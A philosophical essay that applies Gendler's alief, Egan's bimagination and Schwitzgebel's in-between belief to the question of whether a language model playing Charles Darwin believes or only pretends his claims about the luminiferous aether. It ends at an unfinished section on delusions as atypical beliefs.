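# Alief, bimagination and in-between belief as accounts of what a language model's persona holds true

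## Belief, imagination and the claims a language model makes in character

In the philosophy of mind, Tamar Gendler proposed the notion of alief, Andy Egan bimagination, and Eric Schwitzgebel in-between belief. Each notion is meant for cases that neither "she believes it" nor "she is only imagining it" seems to describe fully. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise a similar difficulty, particularly when a model speaks as a character.

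Suppose a user tells a language model to speak as Charles Darwin in 1882 and then asks how light gets from the Sun to the Earth. The model replies that light travels as waves through the luminiferous aether, a thin substance filling all of space. An educated Victorian would probably have agreed, but physicists have since abandoned the aether and now hold that light needs no medium. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) use a statement about the aether in their Darwin experiments because it is false but the historical Darwin would probably have accepted it.

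One reply settles very little. There are at least five ways to follow it up:

1. Ask the same question again, still addressing Darwin.
2. Reword it: "Is the space between the Sun and the Earth quite empty, or does something there carry the light?"
3. Challenge the reply with "Are you sure?" Sturgeon and colleagues use a fixed challenge of this kind, which adds that many experts disagree.
4. Set a task whose answer depends on the claim without mentioning it. Would a lamp light up a wall across a gap that contained nothing whatever? Anyone who reasons from the aether has to answer no.
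5. Put the question outside the character, either in a new conversation with no Darwin in it or after telling the model to drop the role.

"Belief" would be a natural word for whatever lies behind the five answers if the aether claim guided all of them, and "pretense" would do if it guided them only while the model was playing Darwin. Mixed cases are harder to classify. A model might repeat the claim word for word when asked the same question but drop it when the question is reworded. It might keep the claim through every rewording but abandon it when first asked "Are you sure?" Or it might mention the aether in an answer about lamps long after it has stopped playing Darwin.

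### Functional role

Sorting these patterns requires some view of what makes a state a belief. A common approach in philosophy identifies a state by its functional role, meaning what typically causes it and what it typically causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses pain as a deliberately simple example. Bodily injury tends to cause pain, and pain tends to cause the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the pain, some anxiety and, if no stronger desire prevents it, wincing or moaning.

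Functionalism proper is the doctrine that playing such a role is all there is to being a pain or a belief, whether nerve fibers play it in a human or silicon plays it in a hypothetical Martian. This lets one ask about belief in a network without first deciding how far the network resembles a brain. One can also sort states by their functional roles without accepting the whole doctrine. Sturgeon and colleagues do something close to this when they use "belief" as shorthand for a combination of measurements, without claiming that a model literally believes anything.

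A role is a pattern, so no single piece of behavior reveals it. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Gene believes that it is going to rain but still goes out without an umbrella, because he enjoys singing in the rain. Similarly, a skilled actor can wince without being in pain. What someone does depends on the rest of his mind as well as on the belief, so philosophers who try to define a belief by one characteristic action keep facing counterexamples like Gene. The Darwin reply is weak evidence for the same reason. A network could produce the same words because something in it represents the aether as real or because it was instructed to sound like Darwin.

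### Belief, imagination and pretense compared

To believe a claim is to take it to be true, so that the belief guides reasoning and action generally and responds to evidence. To imagine a claim is to represent it as true for the purposes of a fiction, a game or a supposition, without taking it to be true. Philosophers distinguish imagining in this sense from forming mental pictures, since someone who reads in the news that a college is on fire may picture the flames vividly and believe the report. To pretend is to act or speak as if a claim were true while not believing it.

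Kind, in *Philosophical Perspectives on Imagination in the Western Tradition*, uses an example about rain to distinguish belief, imagination and pretense. A woman who believes that it is raining will typically put on a raincoat or take an umbrella when she goes out. If she only imagines rain, she typically does neither. If she is pretending that it is raining, she may fetch a real umbrella, but she may also hold up an empty hand as if it held one, which a believer would hardly do.

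Belief and imagination differ in how they respond to evidence. People who discover that a belief of theirs is false generally think they should give it up, and what they perceive changes their beliefs whether they like it or not. Sinhababu, in *Imagination and Belief*, points out that he can imagine a man juggling pineapples in front of him whenever he chooses, but cannot make himself believe it by intending to, because he can see that there is no such man. Evidence doesn't constrain pretense in this way either. A review of Neil Van Leeuwen's book *Religion as Make-Believe* mentions a child who uses a banana as a telephone; the child knows that it is a banana, so pointing this out refutes nothing. Imagination sometimes aims at the truth, as when Kind's zookeeper tries to imagine where the escaped gorillas have gone, but belief does so by its nature.

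Imagination and belief are much more alike in how they support inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Alan Leslie invited children to a make-believe tea party with empty cups. When one cup tipped over, the children came to imagine that cup as empty and the others as still full, much as people who believed the cups held tea would have updated their beliefs. But people do not freely combine what they imagine with what they believe when they reason. Sinhababu can imagine that he is Spider-Man while believing that Spider-Man does not exist, without concluding that he himself does not exist. He describes Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich's theory of pretense, which explains this by supposing that the mind keeps imagined and believed claims in separate stores. A claim and its denial can then sit in different stores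 without conflict, though neither store can hold both for long.

Belief and imagination also differ in how they affect action. A desire for something, combined with a belief about how to get it, moves a person to act. Imagining a way to get it rarely does, and even in games the effect is limited. Children who make mud pies, for example, do not usually eat them. Some philosophers, including J. David Velleman, hold that imagination motivates a pretender directly, as belief motivates a believer. Others think it does so only through ordinary beliefs and desires about the game. In a language model, effects on action are hard to distinguish from effects on inference, because most of what a model does is produce text. The difference is clearer when the model also runs software or carries out a task for someone.

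Gendler uses the word "quarantine" for the way people keep imagined and pretended events from affecting what they believe and do elsewhere. The children at the tea party do not expect the real table to be wet. Someone who imagines winning the lottery does not expect to find a million dollars in her account at the cash machine. Quarantine sometimes fails, and a person who has just imagined a monster in the closet may hesitate to open the door. Ordinary factual belief has no such boundary on the account of Van Leeuwen (2014), who lists independence from practical setting as a mark of it, along with vulnerability to evidence and the power to govern other attitudes.

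The table below shows what the comparison leads us to expect for the aether claim. Imagination and pretense share a column because, on many accounts, imagining the claim guides the pretender's performance.

| Follow-up | If the claim is a belief | If the claim is imagined for a pretense |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, in character | Aether | Aether |
| Reworded question, in character | Aether | Aether, if the new wording leaves the game running |
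| "Are you sure?" | Aether, unless the challenge supplies a good enough reason to give it up | Whatever Darwin would plausibly reply |
| Task that depends on the claim | Reasons from the aether in any setting | Reasons from the aether only while in character |
| Question outside the character | Aether | No medium needed |

A believer and a competent pretender can give the same answers while the character lasts, so correct reasoning about lamps and gaps in Darwin's voice does not by itself favor belief. The two differ most clearly when questioned outside the character. The table also has no column for a claim that Darwin drops when a user rewords the question and makes again when the user returns to the original wording. We would not expect that pattern from either belief or well-played pretense.

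### How a model comes to speak as Darwin

A language model is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers tune these weights until the network is good at predicting how a piece of text continues. The training text comes from writers of every sort, so the network learns to continue a physics textbook as a physicist would and a Victorian letter as a Victorian would. Developers then train it further, for instance on examples of helpful conversation, until by default it answers as one character, a knowledgeable and polite assistant.

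A "persona" is any character that a model speaks as, including the assistant. Sturgeon and colleagues cite the persona selection model, a 2026 proposal by Samuel Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah. Under this model, the network selects whichever persona best suits the context, because its original training rewarded continuing each text as its writer would. If this is right, someone who asks a question "outside the character" is asking a different character, usually the assistant.

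The simplest way to give a model Darwin's persona is prompting, which means placing instructions before the conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues tell the model that it is Charles Darwin, in Victorian England around 1882. They ask for careful, modest scientific prose, rule out any knowledge of DNA or of science after 1882, and forbid the model to mention that it is playing a role. Prompting does not change the model's weights, so no trace of the persona remains in the network once the prompt is removed.

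Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples, and it changes the model's weights. To fine-tune a model to answer as Darwin, Sturgeon and colleagues had another language model write answers in Darwin's voice to 300 questions, such as "Who are you?" and "Do you believe people can truly change?", and trained the network on those answers. They also gave the fine-tuned model the Darwin prompt when they tested it.

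Researchers can also fine-tune a false claim into a model without giving it a character to play. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a method in which a language model first writes many documents supporting a claim, such as a false fact about Roman concrete or a bad tip for baking cakes. The researchers then train the target model on these documents as though they were more of its original training text. They never tell the model to pretend, so if it later repeats the claim, "pretense" is a less natural word for this than it is for Darwin's aether.

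### What a truth probe measures

A truth probe measures what happens inside the network, whereas all five follow-ups examine what the model writes. As a network processes a sentence, each of its many layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. To build a probe, researchers run the network over statements they know to be true or false, record the activations from one layer, and fit a simple classifier that separates the true statements from the false ones. Sturgeon and colleagues used 800 true and 800 false statements, and recorded the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each. The fitted probe in effect multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products, giving a total that tends to be high for true statements and low for false ones.

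The raw sums mean little by themselves, and they shift with details such as the formatting of a chat. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore rescale them when they compare one model with another. If *z* is the raw sum for a statement, *F* the average for known false statements and *T* the average for known true ones, the rescaled score is

(*z* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*).

On this scale, false statements score 0 on average and true statements score 1, though individual statements can fall below 0 or above 1. A score of 0.5 for the aether statement would put it halfway between the two averages, but would not mean that the model gives the aether a fifty per cent chance of existing.

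The experimenters can compare the score with and without the Darwin prompt to see how far the statement has moved toward the true end. After fine-tuning, they train a new probe on the altered network, because fine-tuning may have changed which combination of activations separates truths from falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues allow that the probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is, and the aether statement was chosen to sound plausible, unlike "Paris is the capital of Germany". A probe score is therefore best treated as one more part of the pattern, alongside the five answers.

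### Three meanings of "in between"

Of alief, bimagination and in-between belief, only bimagination lies between belief and imagination. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) describes alief, an automatic and associative response to a cue, as "a more primitive state than either belief or imagination". Alief prompts behavior directly, whereas a belief does so only in combination with a desire. Egan's bimagination is a single state that plays part of the role of belief and part of the role of imagination, which places it on a continuum between them. Kind notes that most philosophers doubt there is such a continuum and treat belief and imagination as two distinct attitudes.

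In-between belief adds no new attitude. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes people whose belief in a claim is incomplete, so that it is not quite right to say either that they believe it or that they don't. On that view, a mixed set of answers about the aether could simply be what partly believing a claim amounts to, with no special state behind it.

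## Alief: automatic responses that run against what one believes

Gendler's *Alief and Belief* (2008) begins with a newspaper reporter's account of the Skywalk, a glass-floored walkway that extends 70 feet beyond the rim of the Grand Canyon, about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. The reporter described a woman clutching the glass side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, afraid to move toward the transparent middle. Gendler is mainly interested in the visitors who do reach the middle. She thinks they must believe that the floor will hold, because nobody with any doubt about it would willingly step out at that height. They may still feel afraid and hesitate, and she attributes this to an alief, a state that exists alongside the belief and conflicts with it.

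A less dramatic example comes from one of her own trips. She had left her wallet at home in New Haven, so she borrowed cash from a friend when she reached Baltimore. While thanking him and explaining that she didn't have her wallet, she began searching her bag for the wallet to put the money away. She also discusses Charles, a filmgoer invented by the philosopher Kendall Walton. Charles shrieks and grips his chair when the slime in a horror film seems to come straight at him.

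On Gendler's account, all these people know the facts. They would state them without hesitation if asked, and would bet and reason accordingly. She finds several ordinary explanations for their mismatched behavior inadequate. They are not trying to deceive anyone, and they are not deceiving themselves, since they readily admit to the belief that their behavior doesn't fit. Nor are they allowing for a small risk. Charles does not leave the cinema relieved that the slime happened to stay on the screen. Forgetting cannot fully explain the behavior, because Gendler was talking about her missing wallet when she looked for it.

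### What makes up an alief

A typical alief has three parts: a representation of something, a feeling, and a readiness to act. On the Skywalk, these are the look of a sheer drop, fear, and an impulse to back away. The parts are associated, so they tend to become active together. The impulse makes a retreat more likely, but a visitor can have the alief and still walk on. A person can also have an alief while it is inactive, provided the right sight or thought would activate it.

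Gendler chose the name because alief is associative, automatic and arational. It is automatic because a cue triggers it without the person deciding anything, and the person may not even notice. It is arational because nobody reaches it by reasoning, good or bad. She adds that aliefs usually involve feeling and prompt action, that other animals have them, and that they develop before belief and imagination. The companion paper, *Alief in Action (and Reaction)* (Gendler, 2008), gives a shorter definition of an alief as, roughly, an innate or habitual tendency to respond to an apparent stimulus in a particular way. The stimulus need only be apparent, so the Skywalk can trigger an alief by looking like a cliff edge.

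Gendler calls her account provisional, and parts of it leave open how far alief could extend beyond humans and animals. She allows that some aliefs may lack an obvious feeling or a clear readiness to move, if they are similar enough to typical ones. But she also describes alief as a state in the brain of a conscious subject.

### Sugar labeled as poison

Much of the evidence in *Alief and Belief* comes from the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues. In one of their experiments, subjects first ate a square piece of good chocolate fudge. The experimenters then offered them two more pieces, one shaped like a disc or muffin and the other like realistic dog feces. They made sure subjects knew that the two pieces came from the same source and differed only in shape. Subjects were still strikingly reluctant to eat the piece that looked like feces.

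In a study that Gendler dates to 1986, subjects watched someone pour sugar into two bottles. They then labeled one bottle "sugar" and the other "sodium cyanide", choosing which label went on which bottle. They were still reluctant to consume sugar from the bottle labeled as cyanide, even though, Rozin reported, they knew this was foolish.

Rozin's team ran a follow-up four years later. The experimenter poured cane sugar from a commercial container into two brown bottles in front of each subject, who again decided which bottle got which label. One of the new labels read "sucrose, table sugar". The other read "not sodium cyanide, not poison" and carried a red skull and crossbones preceded by the word "not". The experimenter then stirred sugar from each bottle into its own cup of unsweetened red Kool-Aid, with a new spoon for each, and the subject chose which cup to drink from. Subjects were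 still considerably reluctant to drink from the cup with sugar from the "not poison" bottle, though the effect was somewhat weaker than in the original study.

Gendler also relies on priming experiments, in which exposure to certain words seems to change what people do next. In the best known, subjects walked more slowly to the elevator after unscrambling sentences containing words such as "bingo" and "retired". Psychologists have since had trouble reproducing several such results, so the Skywalk and bottle examples are a safer basis for her argument.

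### The case against belief and imagination

The subjects could not plausibly have believed the sugar was poison, because they had seen where it came from. A more plausible explanation is that they imagined it was. A label reading "sodium cyanide" might well lead someone to imagine that the bottle contains cyanide, and that might make her hesitate. Gendler uses the follow-up to answer this explanation, because anyone who imagines what the second label describes imagines a bottle *without* cyanide in it.

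A defender of imagination could say that subjects first imagine the poison and then cancel the imagining. Gendler finds it hard to see how a canceled imagining could still make a person hesitate when she has disbelieved its content all along. She finds it simpler to suppose that the word "cyanide" triggers fear by association, even when "not" comes before it. Believing or imagining something means regarding it as true in some way, but alief doesn't require this, because a word can trigger associations whether a person affirms, denies or merely reads it.

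Aliefs should therefore be unusually sensitive to wording. Someone may keep firmly in mind that "not poison" and "safe to consume" apply to the same things, yet feel uneasy only at the first phrase. A person with a fear of the number thirteen might react to "13" but not to "7 + 6". Gendler calls aliefs "hyperopaque" for this reason. She contrasts them with imagination, where someone who keeps in mind that two descriptions are equivalent imagines the same thing under both. The contrast may not be so sharp. Two people could imagine the same thing under different descriptions and feel very differently about it, and in Rozin's experiments the feelings vary with the label more than the content does.

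Gendler also distinguishes alief from belief and imagining by how each relates to evidence and choice. An alief, like an imagining but unlike a belief, can outlast the discovery that a claim is false. Imagining what one disbelieves breaks no rule, but an alief that conflicts with one's beliefs is a kind of failing, because actions should fit how things are. And people can mostly imagine what they like, but they can't acquire a new alief just by deciding to. That takes repetition or an indirect method, such as setting one's watch five minutes fast, which can make one hurry even though one knows the watch is wrong.

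Gendler also distinguishes alief from what the philosopher H. H. Price called half-belief, which disappears when enough is at stake. Price's example is a man who normally avoids walking under ladders but walks under one without a qualm when he is about to miss a train. Gendler imagines that her child is in danger on the far side of a chasm and the only bridge is made of glass. She expects that she would cross it but still shudder.

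### Whether familiar states are enough

Philosophers who reject alief mostly accept that people tremble on the Skywalk, but they doubt that explaining this requires a new kind of mental state. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires fully explain many of Gendler's cases. A critic can also explain different cases in different ways. Charles's shriek might come from imagination, the Skywalk visitor's dizziness from perception, and the search for the wallet from habit.

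Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, describes three ways to explain why someone affirms one thing and does another. One can judge the person irrational for holding contradictory beliefs, divide her mind into fragments with different beliefs, or add a new type of state, such as alief. He objects to the last option partly because he thinks similar reasoning would justify adding many other states. He also thinks the existing categories are richer than advocates of alief tend to notice, since they include considered judgments, explicit beliefs, implicit beliefs that a person has never put into words, and beliefs that she would form if she drew an obvious conclusion. Thompson does not find a conflict between a considered judgment and an implicit belief mysterious enough to require a new type of state.

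This would be a good objection in the case of the wallet search or of prejudice that someone sincerely disowns, but it is less convincing for the fudge. The subject would have to keep implicitly believing that the fudge is feces after having just eaten some of the same fudge, and this belief would have to have almost no effect on what she says, bets or infers.

Mandelbaum (2013), in *Against Alief*, poses a dilemma about what aliefs contain. Their representational part may be propositional, meaning it is structured like a sentence and can be true or false, or it may consist only of associated ideas. Gendler allows for both. If that part is propositional, Mandelbaum argues, nothing on Gendler's list sets alief apart from belief. The belief that there is a tiger in one's bed also comes with fear and a readiness to run, and beliefs too can be unconscious, inactive or triggered by one's surroundings.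 Even the concept of a penguin makes people quicker to say "penguin". He cites early evidence that every concept carries a faint positive or negative feeling, which would mean that no belief is without feeling.

Mandelbaum thinks that aliefs cannot explain Rozin's results if they contain only associated ideas. The ideas *cyanide*, *dangerous* and *avoid* might pass through a subject's mind one after another, but this would not explain why she avoids the bottle and not the window. He thinks only a thought with the structure of "that is dangerous cyanide" can connect the danger to the bottle. A defender of Gendler might answer that perception makes the connection, since the subject is looking at the bottle when the fear arises. Or she might concede that aliefs have enough structure to be about a particular object, but less than beliefs have.

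Mandelbaum also argues that these states take part in inferences, which mere associations cannot do. He expects subjects to infer that other people would avoid the cyanide bottle too, but this example is weak, because anyone who knows that people are squeamish about labels could predict that from an ordinary belief. His better example is that fans will pay a great deal for clothing a celebrity has worn, but much less if someone has washed it since. They don't claim to believe that the actor George Clooney leaves an essence in a bandana, yet they behave as if washing had removed one. Neither a positive association with Clooney nor a negative association with washing explains the drop in price. It looks as though fans combine an unavowed thought about the bandana with knowledge of what washing does.

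Mandelbaum says that to change his mind, a defender of alief would need to find a state with propositional content that persists despite contrary evidence when a belief would not. He warns that this will be difficult to show, because beliefs often persist despite contrary evidence too. Members of doomsday cults, for example, have become more confident after the predicted date passed.

Andy Egan, who proposed bimagination, raised another worry with Gendler, that alief is three states that happen to occur together rather than one. She replies that needing three words to describe something does not show that it has three separable parts. She suggests that belief and desire may have developed out of more basic clusters, such as a baby's combination of its mother's presence, comfort and pursing its lips to drink. This shows only that alief could be a single state. Mandelbaum points out that a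 single component explains each reaction in her examples. Fear explains why the visitor feels afraid, and the motor response explains the impulse to step back. He wants an example of behavior that only the whole cluster explains.

Glüer and Wikforss (2013), in *Aiming at Truth*, argue that alief can't help motivate intentional action, which philosophers traditionally explain by a belief and a desire. If an alief gives the person something like a reason for what she does, it is hard to distinguish from an irrational belief, and if it is sufficiently unlike a belief, what it explains no longer looks like intentional action. This is a real problem for Gendler, who holds that alief governs much of what people do from moment to moment. It would be much less serious for someone who used alief only to explain the trembling.

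### A smaller role for alief

Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, defends alief in roughly this reduced form. She thinks Gendler and her critics both wrongly assume that one explanation must fit every case. On her view, the biological function of belief is to track how things are and, together with desire, to guide action, while the function of alief is to speed up reactions. An alief prepares a feeling and a movement, and the belief system then either carries the movement through or overrules it. An overruled alief still modifies what the person does, for example by making their step onto the glass shaky.

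Someone may sincerely judge that the Skywalk is safe but behave in some respects as if it were not. To test whether she also believes it is dangerous, Albahari asks how she would typically act and feel, given her desires, if she did. If that matches what she does, she probably has both beliefs. If she behaves like someone who believes it is safe, only more nervously, the nervousness is probably due to an alief.

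By this test the ordinary hesitant visitor has an alief, since someone who really thought she was in danger would not walk out smiling for a photograph. A person with a phobia who refuses to step onto the glass, or is terrified to find herself there, has contradictory beliefs. Albahari treats racial bias in the same way. She attributes aliefs to people who act fairly and show a bias only on psychological tests, for instance by being quicker to take an ambiguous image for a gun after seeing a black face. She attributes contradictory beliefs to a professor who says that all races are equally intelligent but is regularly skeptical of what her black students say. Schwitzgebel treats the professor's case as in-between belief. Albahari does use that category for a man who flips a light switch although he knows that the bulb is broken. She gives him an in-between belief that the bulb works, because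 he does more than twitch toward the switch but stops as soon as he notices.

Her account answers part of Mandelbaum's challenge by giving the cluster a distinct role. She also concedes much to the critics, because on her account many of the cases in which people do something substantial against their avowed views involve belief, or part of one, and alief explains only the hesitations.

### Learned associations in language models

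The Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, defines an alief as a belief-like attitude, behavior or expectation that can coexist with a contrary belief. This definition may be too easy to apply to a language model, since almost any inconsistency in the model's answers would count as an alief. Gendler's fuller account is more useful because it specifies what should trigger the response and what should fail to stop it.

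The best case for alief in a language model begins with the fact that training gives the model strong associations between particular wordings and what usually follows them. A familiar wording might therefore trigger the usual continuation even when the model has just accepted something that rules that continuation out.

A well-known riddle offers a simple illustration. A man dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to a hospital, where the surgeon exclaims, "I can't operate on him, he's my son!" The surgeon is the boy's mother. Suppose someone changes the text so that it plainly states that the surgeon is the boy's father, and a model still answers "his mother", yet correctly replies that the surgeon is the father when asked what the text states. This would resemble the "not poison" label quite closely, because the model can repeat the correction but still responds to the familiar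 cue.

One wrong answer wouldn't show this, since the model might be bad at the reasoning. An experimenter could test for that by putting the same facts into a story with no crash, hospital or surgeon. If the model answers correctly there, the familiar wording probably caused the error. If it fails there too, alief adds nothing to the explanation.

Stereotypes would make a closer parallel with the human cases. Thompson describes the Implicit Association Test, which shows that many people who call themselves egalitarians associate white faces with positive characteristics and black faces with negative ones. An experimenter could ask a model whether it endorses a stereotype and, in a separate conversation, ask it to match names with pleasant and unpleasant words. If the model rejected the stereotype but its matches followed it, the matches would look like an alief that conflicts with a belief,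 provided the rejection expressed something like a belief. Developers train models to reject stereotypes, however, and a model might produce the rejection as automatically as the matches. It would then have two associations and no belief for either to conflict with. In the human cases, Gendler considers how people would bet, what they would infer and how they behave overall, as well as what they say they believe. One would want the same range of evidence about a model.

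If the model also favored one group when choosing between job applicants, Albahari's test would point to a conflicting belief, because the association would be guiding the decision and not just influencing it slightly.

The three parts of an alief are harder to find in a model. Nothing in it clearly corresponds to fear or disgust. A higher probability of certain words coming next is perhaps the closest match to a readiness to act, but any state that affects a model's output changes these probabilities, including anything we might call its beliefs. Mandelbaum similarly objects that beliefs and concepts also prepare people for action. Gendler allows for aliefs without an obvious feeling or motor routine, which makes the concept easier to apply to models, but she also describes alief as a state of a conscious subject, which may rule them out altogether. The association itself carries over most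 clearly, including the way it depends on wording and persists after correction. This describes a recognizable kind of error, but a model could make such errors without a distinct kind of mental state causing them.

### Alief and Darwin's aether

A model speaking as Darwin asserts fluently that there is an aether and can reason from that claim. It may explain why light needs an aether and what would follow if there were none. Rozin's subjects, by contrast, disown the idea that the sugar is dangerous, and it shows only in their reluctance. Alief is therefore a poor description of the aether claim while the model stays in character. It fits better if the aether comes up where the model disowns it, for instance if the default assistant says that light needs no medium and then mentions the aether in its next answer.

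The account makes distinctive predictions about such cases. The trigger should be a particular wording, so a question about "the luminiferous medium" might get an answer that assumes the aether exists, while a modern question about empty space would not, even if the model agrees that the two questions are equivalent. Correction should have little lasting effect, so a model asked "Are you sure?" might withdraw the claim and then repeat it the next time the old phrase appears. The lamp problem, whose answer depends on whether the aether exists but which never mentions it, should get an ordinary modern answer, because it contains no cue and associations don't supply premises for reasoning.

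Whether developers produced the character by fine-tuning or by prompting should also matter. People acquire aliefs through repetition, and fine-tuning on many examples is a plausible counterpart. A prompt could trigger associations the model already has, but it could not give the model new ones because it doesn't change the weights. If the model still talked about the aether after fine-tuning whenever a question sounded Victorian, further training should work better than telling it that the aether doesn't exist.

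An alief could also run in the opposite direction. A model playing Darwin may say, sincerely enough in his voice, that it has never heard of DNA. If a user then mentions a double helix and the model starts talking about base pairs, it is responding automatically from modern knowledge that contradicts what the character professes.

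## Bimagination: a single state between believing and imagining

Andy Egan's notion of bimagination is meant to describe people who insist that a claim is true but don't live as if it were. This is nearly the reverse of alief, where people disown the content. Egan's main example is the Capgras delusion, in which someone maintains that an impostor has replaced a spouse, another relative or sometimes a pet.

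Sinhababu retells the case of Fred, a 59-year-old man who came home and asked his wife, Wilma, where Wilma was. She said she was right there. Fred firmly denied that she was his wife and said that Wilma had probably gone out and would come back later. He was oddly calm for a man who thought he was talking to his wife's double. Miyazono (2019), in *How to Distinguish Belief from Imagination*, quotes the psychologists Tony Stone and Andrew Young, who note that some patients act much as their delusion would suggest, but many state it firmly and then do little about it.

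### Egan's argument from delusion

Egan proposed bimagination in *Imagination, Delusion, and Self-Deception*, a 2009 book chapter. In Sinhababu and Kind's reconstruction in *Why We Need Imagination*, his argument begins by comparing what the delusion does with the functional roles of belief and imagination.

| Part of the role | Typical belief | Typical imagining | Capgras delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
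| Origin | Evidence | Choice, a story, a passing thought | No ordinary evidence |
| Contrary evidence | Usually weakens it | Need not affect it | Rarely weakens it |
| Sincere assertion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Feelings | Whatever the news would warrant | More limited | Often strong fear and anger |
| Action | Wide effects | Few effects outside a game | Uneven: some patients attack the "impostor", but many do little |
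| Other beliefs | Adjust to fit | Stay as they were | Mostly stay as they were |

If Fred simply believed that this woman was a double, we would expect him to wonder who she was, how she came to look like Wilma and whether Wilma was safe. But patients seldom work out a view of the world in which the replacement makes sense. If Fred were only imagining a double, it would be hard to explain why he sincerely told his wife that she was someone else, or why other patients become frightened and violent.

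Egan questions what he calls the "all-or-nothing-roles view", which allows a state to have the whole role of belief or the whole role of imagination but no mixture. Each role has several parts, and these need not always occur together. A state could produce assertions and fear, as beliefs do, but leave the person's other beliefs unchanged, as imaginings do. Egan sees "no principled reason to think that we can't get a spectrum of cases", with clear imaginings at one end and clear beliefs at the other. He places delusions in the middle and calls the middle state bimagination.

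He doesn't expect such states to be common, because they are maladaptive. A man gains nothing from a state that makes him afraid of his wife but doesn't make him look for the person he thinks is missing.

The argument makes a much better case that mixed roles are possible than that delusions are mixed states. The possibility follows fairly easily once we identify mental states by what they do. The claim about delusions requires that no ordinary state in unusual circumstances would explain them equally well, and most of the objections are aimed at this requirement.

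Bimagination is also easy to confuse with uncertainty. Bayne (2010) points out in *Delusions as Doxastic States* that believing something to some degree is still believing it. A man who thought it fifty per cent likely that a stranger had replaced his wife would be very worried and would try to find out.

Egan extends his approach to self-deception. A father, for example, might insist that his son is innocent of a terrible crime despite strong evidence of guilt. He says so sincerely and defends his son to the neighbors, so his state has some of the effects of belief. But it seems to persist because he wants his son to be innocent. The state therefore looks more like a mixture of belief and desire than of belief and imagination, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on delusion cites Egan for features that delusions share with desires. If such mixtures exist too, bimagination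 is only one kind of mixed state. The extension is less persuasive than the original case, though, because a desire can bias a belief without becoming part of it. A biased belief in his son's innocence would explain most of what the father does.

### An imagining mistaken for a belief

Gregory Currie had already proposed that delusional patients are imagining and fail to realize it. *Imagination, Delusion and Hallucinations* (Currie 2000) builds on the psychologist Chris Frith's claim that a loss of the sense of agency is central to schizophrenia. A person is normally aware, to some degree, that she is producing an imagining herself. Without that awareness, she may think the world has impressed it on her, and so mistake it for a belief.

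This explains why the patient doesn't search for his real wife, since he only imagines that she is gone, and why he sounds sincere, since he is honestly reporting what he thinks he believes. But his mistake should turn the imagining into a belief. If he thinks he believes that his wife is missing, he will treat that as true, and treating something as true is most of what believing it amounts to. The blog post *Imagination and delusion* makes this objection and adds that there is independent evidence that imaginings lead to beliefs.

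Noordhof, in *Delusion and Non-Doxasticism*, finds a further problem in how the account handles contradictions. Currie can explain why the delusion coexists with beliefs that contradict it, because people can imagine something while believing the opposite. But the patient thinks the delusion is one of his beliefs, so from his point of view he has two contradictory beliefs, and he should be as troubled as anyone else who notices that. Noordhof also repeats a question from Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie about why the patient can't recognize this imagining as imagining when he can recognize most of his others.

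On Egan's account, sincere assertion is one of the belief-like parts of the state, so the patient doesn't have to be mistaken about his own mind. But a version of the self-correction problem remains, because Egan needs to explain why a patient who keeps asserting the claim, and hearing himself assert it, doesn't gradually come to believe it fully.

Miyazono considers the theory that people learn what they believe by observing their own behavior. On that theory, a patient in the state Currie describes should conclude that he is imagining, and one in the state Egan describes might conclude that he is in something intermediate. In fact, patients often say that they *believe* the delusion. Miyazono takes this to count against this theory of self-knowledge. It also shows that a confident "I believe it" is compatible with all three accounts of the patient's state.

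### Absorbed play

Schellenberg (2013), in *Belief and Desire in Imagination and Immersion*, argues for a continuum between imagination and belief without relying on cases of illness. Her evidence is immersion, the state of children absorbed in a game or actors absorbed in a part. Schellenberg thinks someone immersed in imagining that they are a talented wizard may start to take this to be true, as a believer would. The change can be too gradual to notice, and partway through, the person's state may be as hard to classify as a shade between yellow and red.

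Liao and Doggett open their reply, *The Imagination Box* (2014), with Jim Carrey's performance as the comedian Andy Kaufman in the film *Man on the Moon*. According to his friend Bob Zmuda, Carrey was himself for only two of the 85 days of shooting. The rest of the time he was Kaufman or Tony Clifton, one of Kaufman's alter egos, and afterwards he had trouble getting rid of Clifton.

Liao and Doggett think that Schellenberg misdescribes the transition. They imagine a mother who reluctantly joins her daughter's game of cops and robbers and gradually becomes absorbed in it. At the start she *believes* that she is a mother pretending to be a cop, and by the end she *imagines* that she is a cop. Both the attitude and its content have changed, but she never comes to believe that she is a cop. A continuum of attitudes can't account for the change of content. Sinhababu repeats another of their points,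 that if the mother even partly believed she was a cop, she might notice that the police department had never paid her and call to ask why.

Kind similarly observes that two children pretending to be cats may meow when someone speaks to them and paw at the door, but probably won't eat from a bowl of cat food. If their parents put on a favorite video, they will get up and sit on the couch. She adds that a smooth transition doesn't require an intermediate state, since people pass from love to hate without feeling something that is partly each.

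Schellenberg could answer that the children's state is belief-like only to some degree, which might be enough to make them paw at the door but not to make them eat cat food. But then it is hard to say how the state differs from imagining something very intently. Her own account of acting out an imagining makes the difference even harder to state. She argues that a child playing a crocodile has to keep believing that her arms are arms in order to use them as jaws. That belief limits how far the child can take it to be true that she is a crocodile. *Immersion is Attention / Becoming Immersed* (Liao, 2017) explains immersion by attention, without adding a new attitude.

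Egan's argument can hold even though Schellenberg's fails, because Capgras patients don't drop the delusion when everyday life interrupts. But immersion shows that ordinary imagining can produce quite a lot of belief-like behavior, so such behavior is weaker evidence for a mixed state than it might first appear.

### Whether delusions could be atypical beliefs

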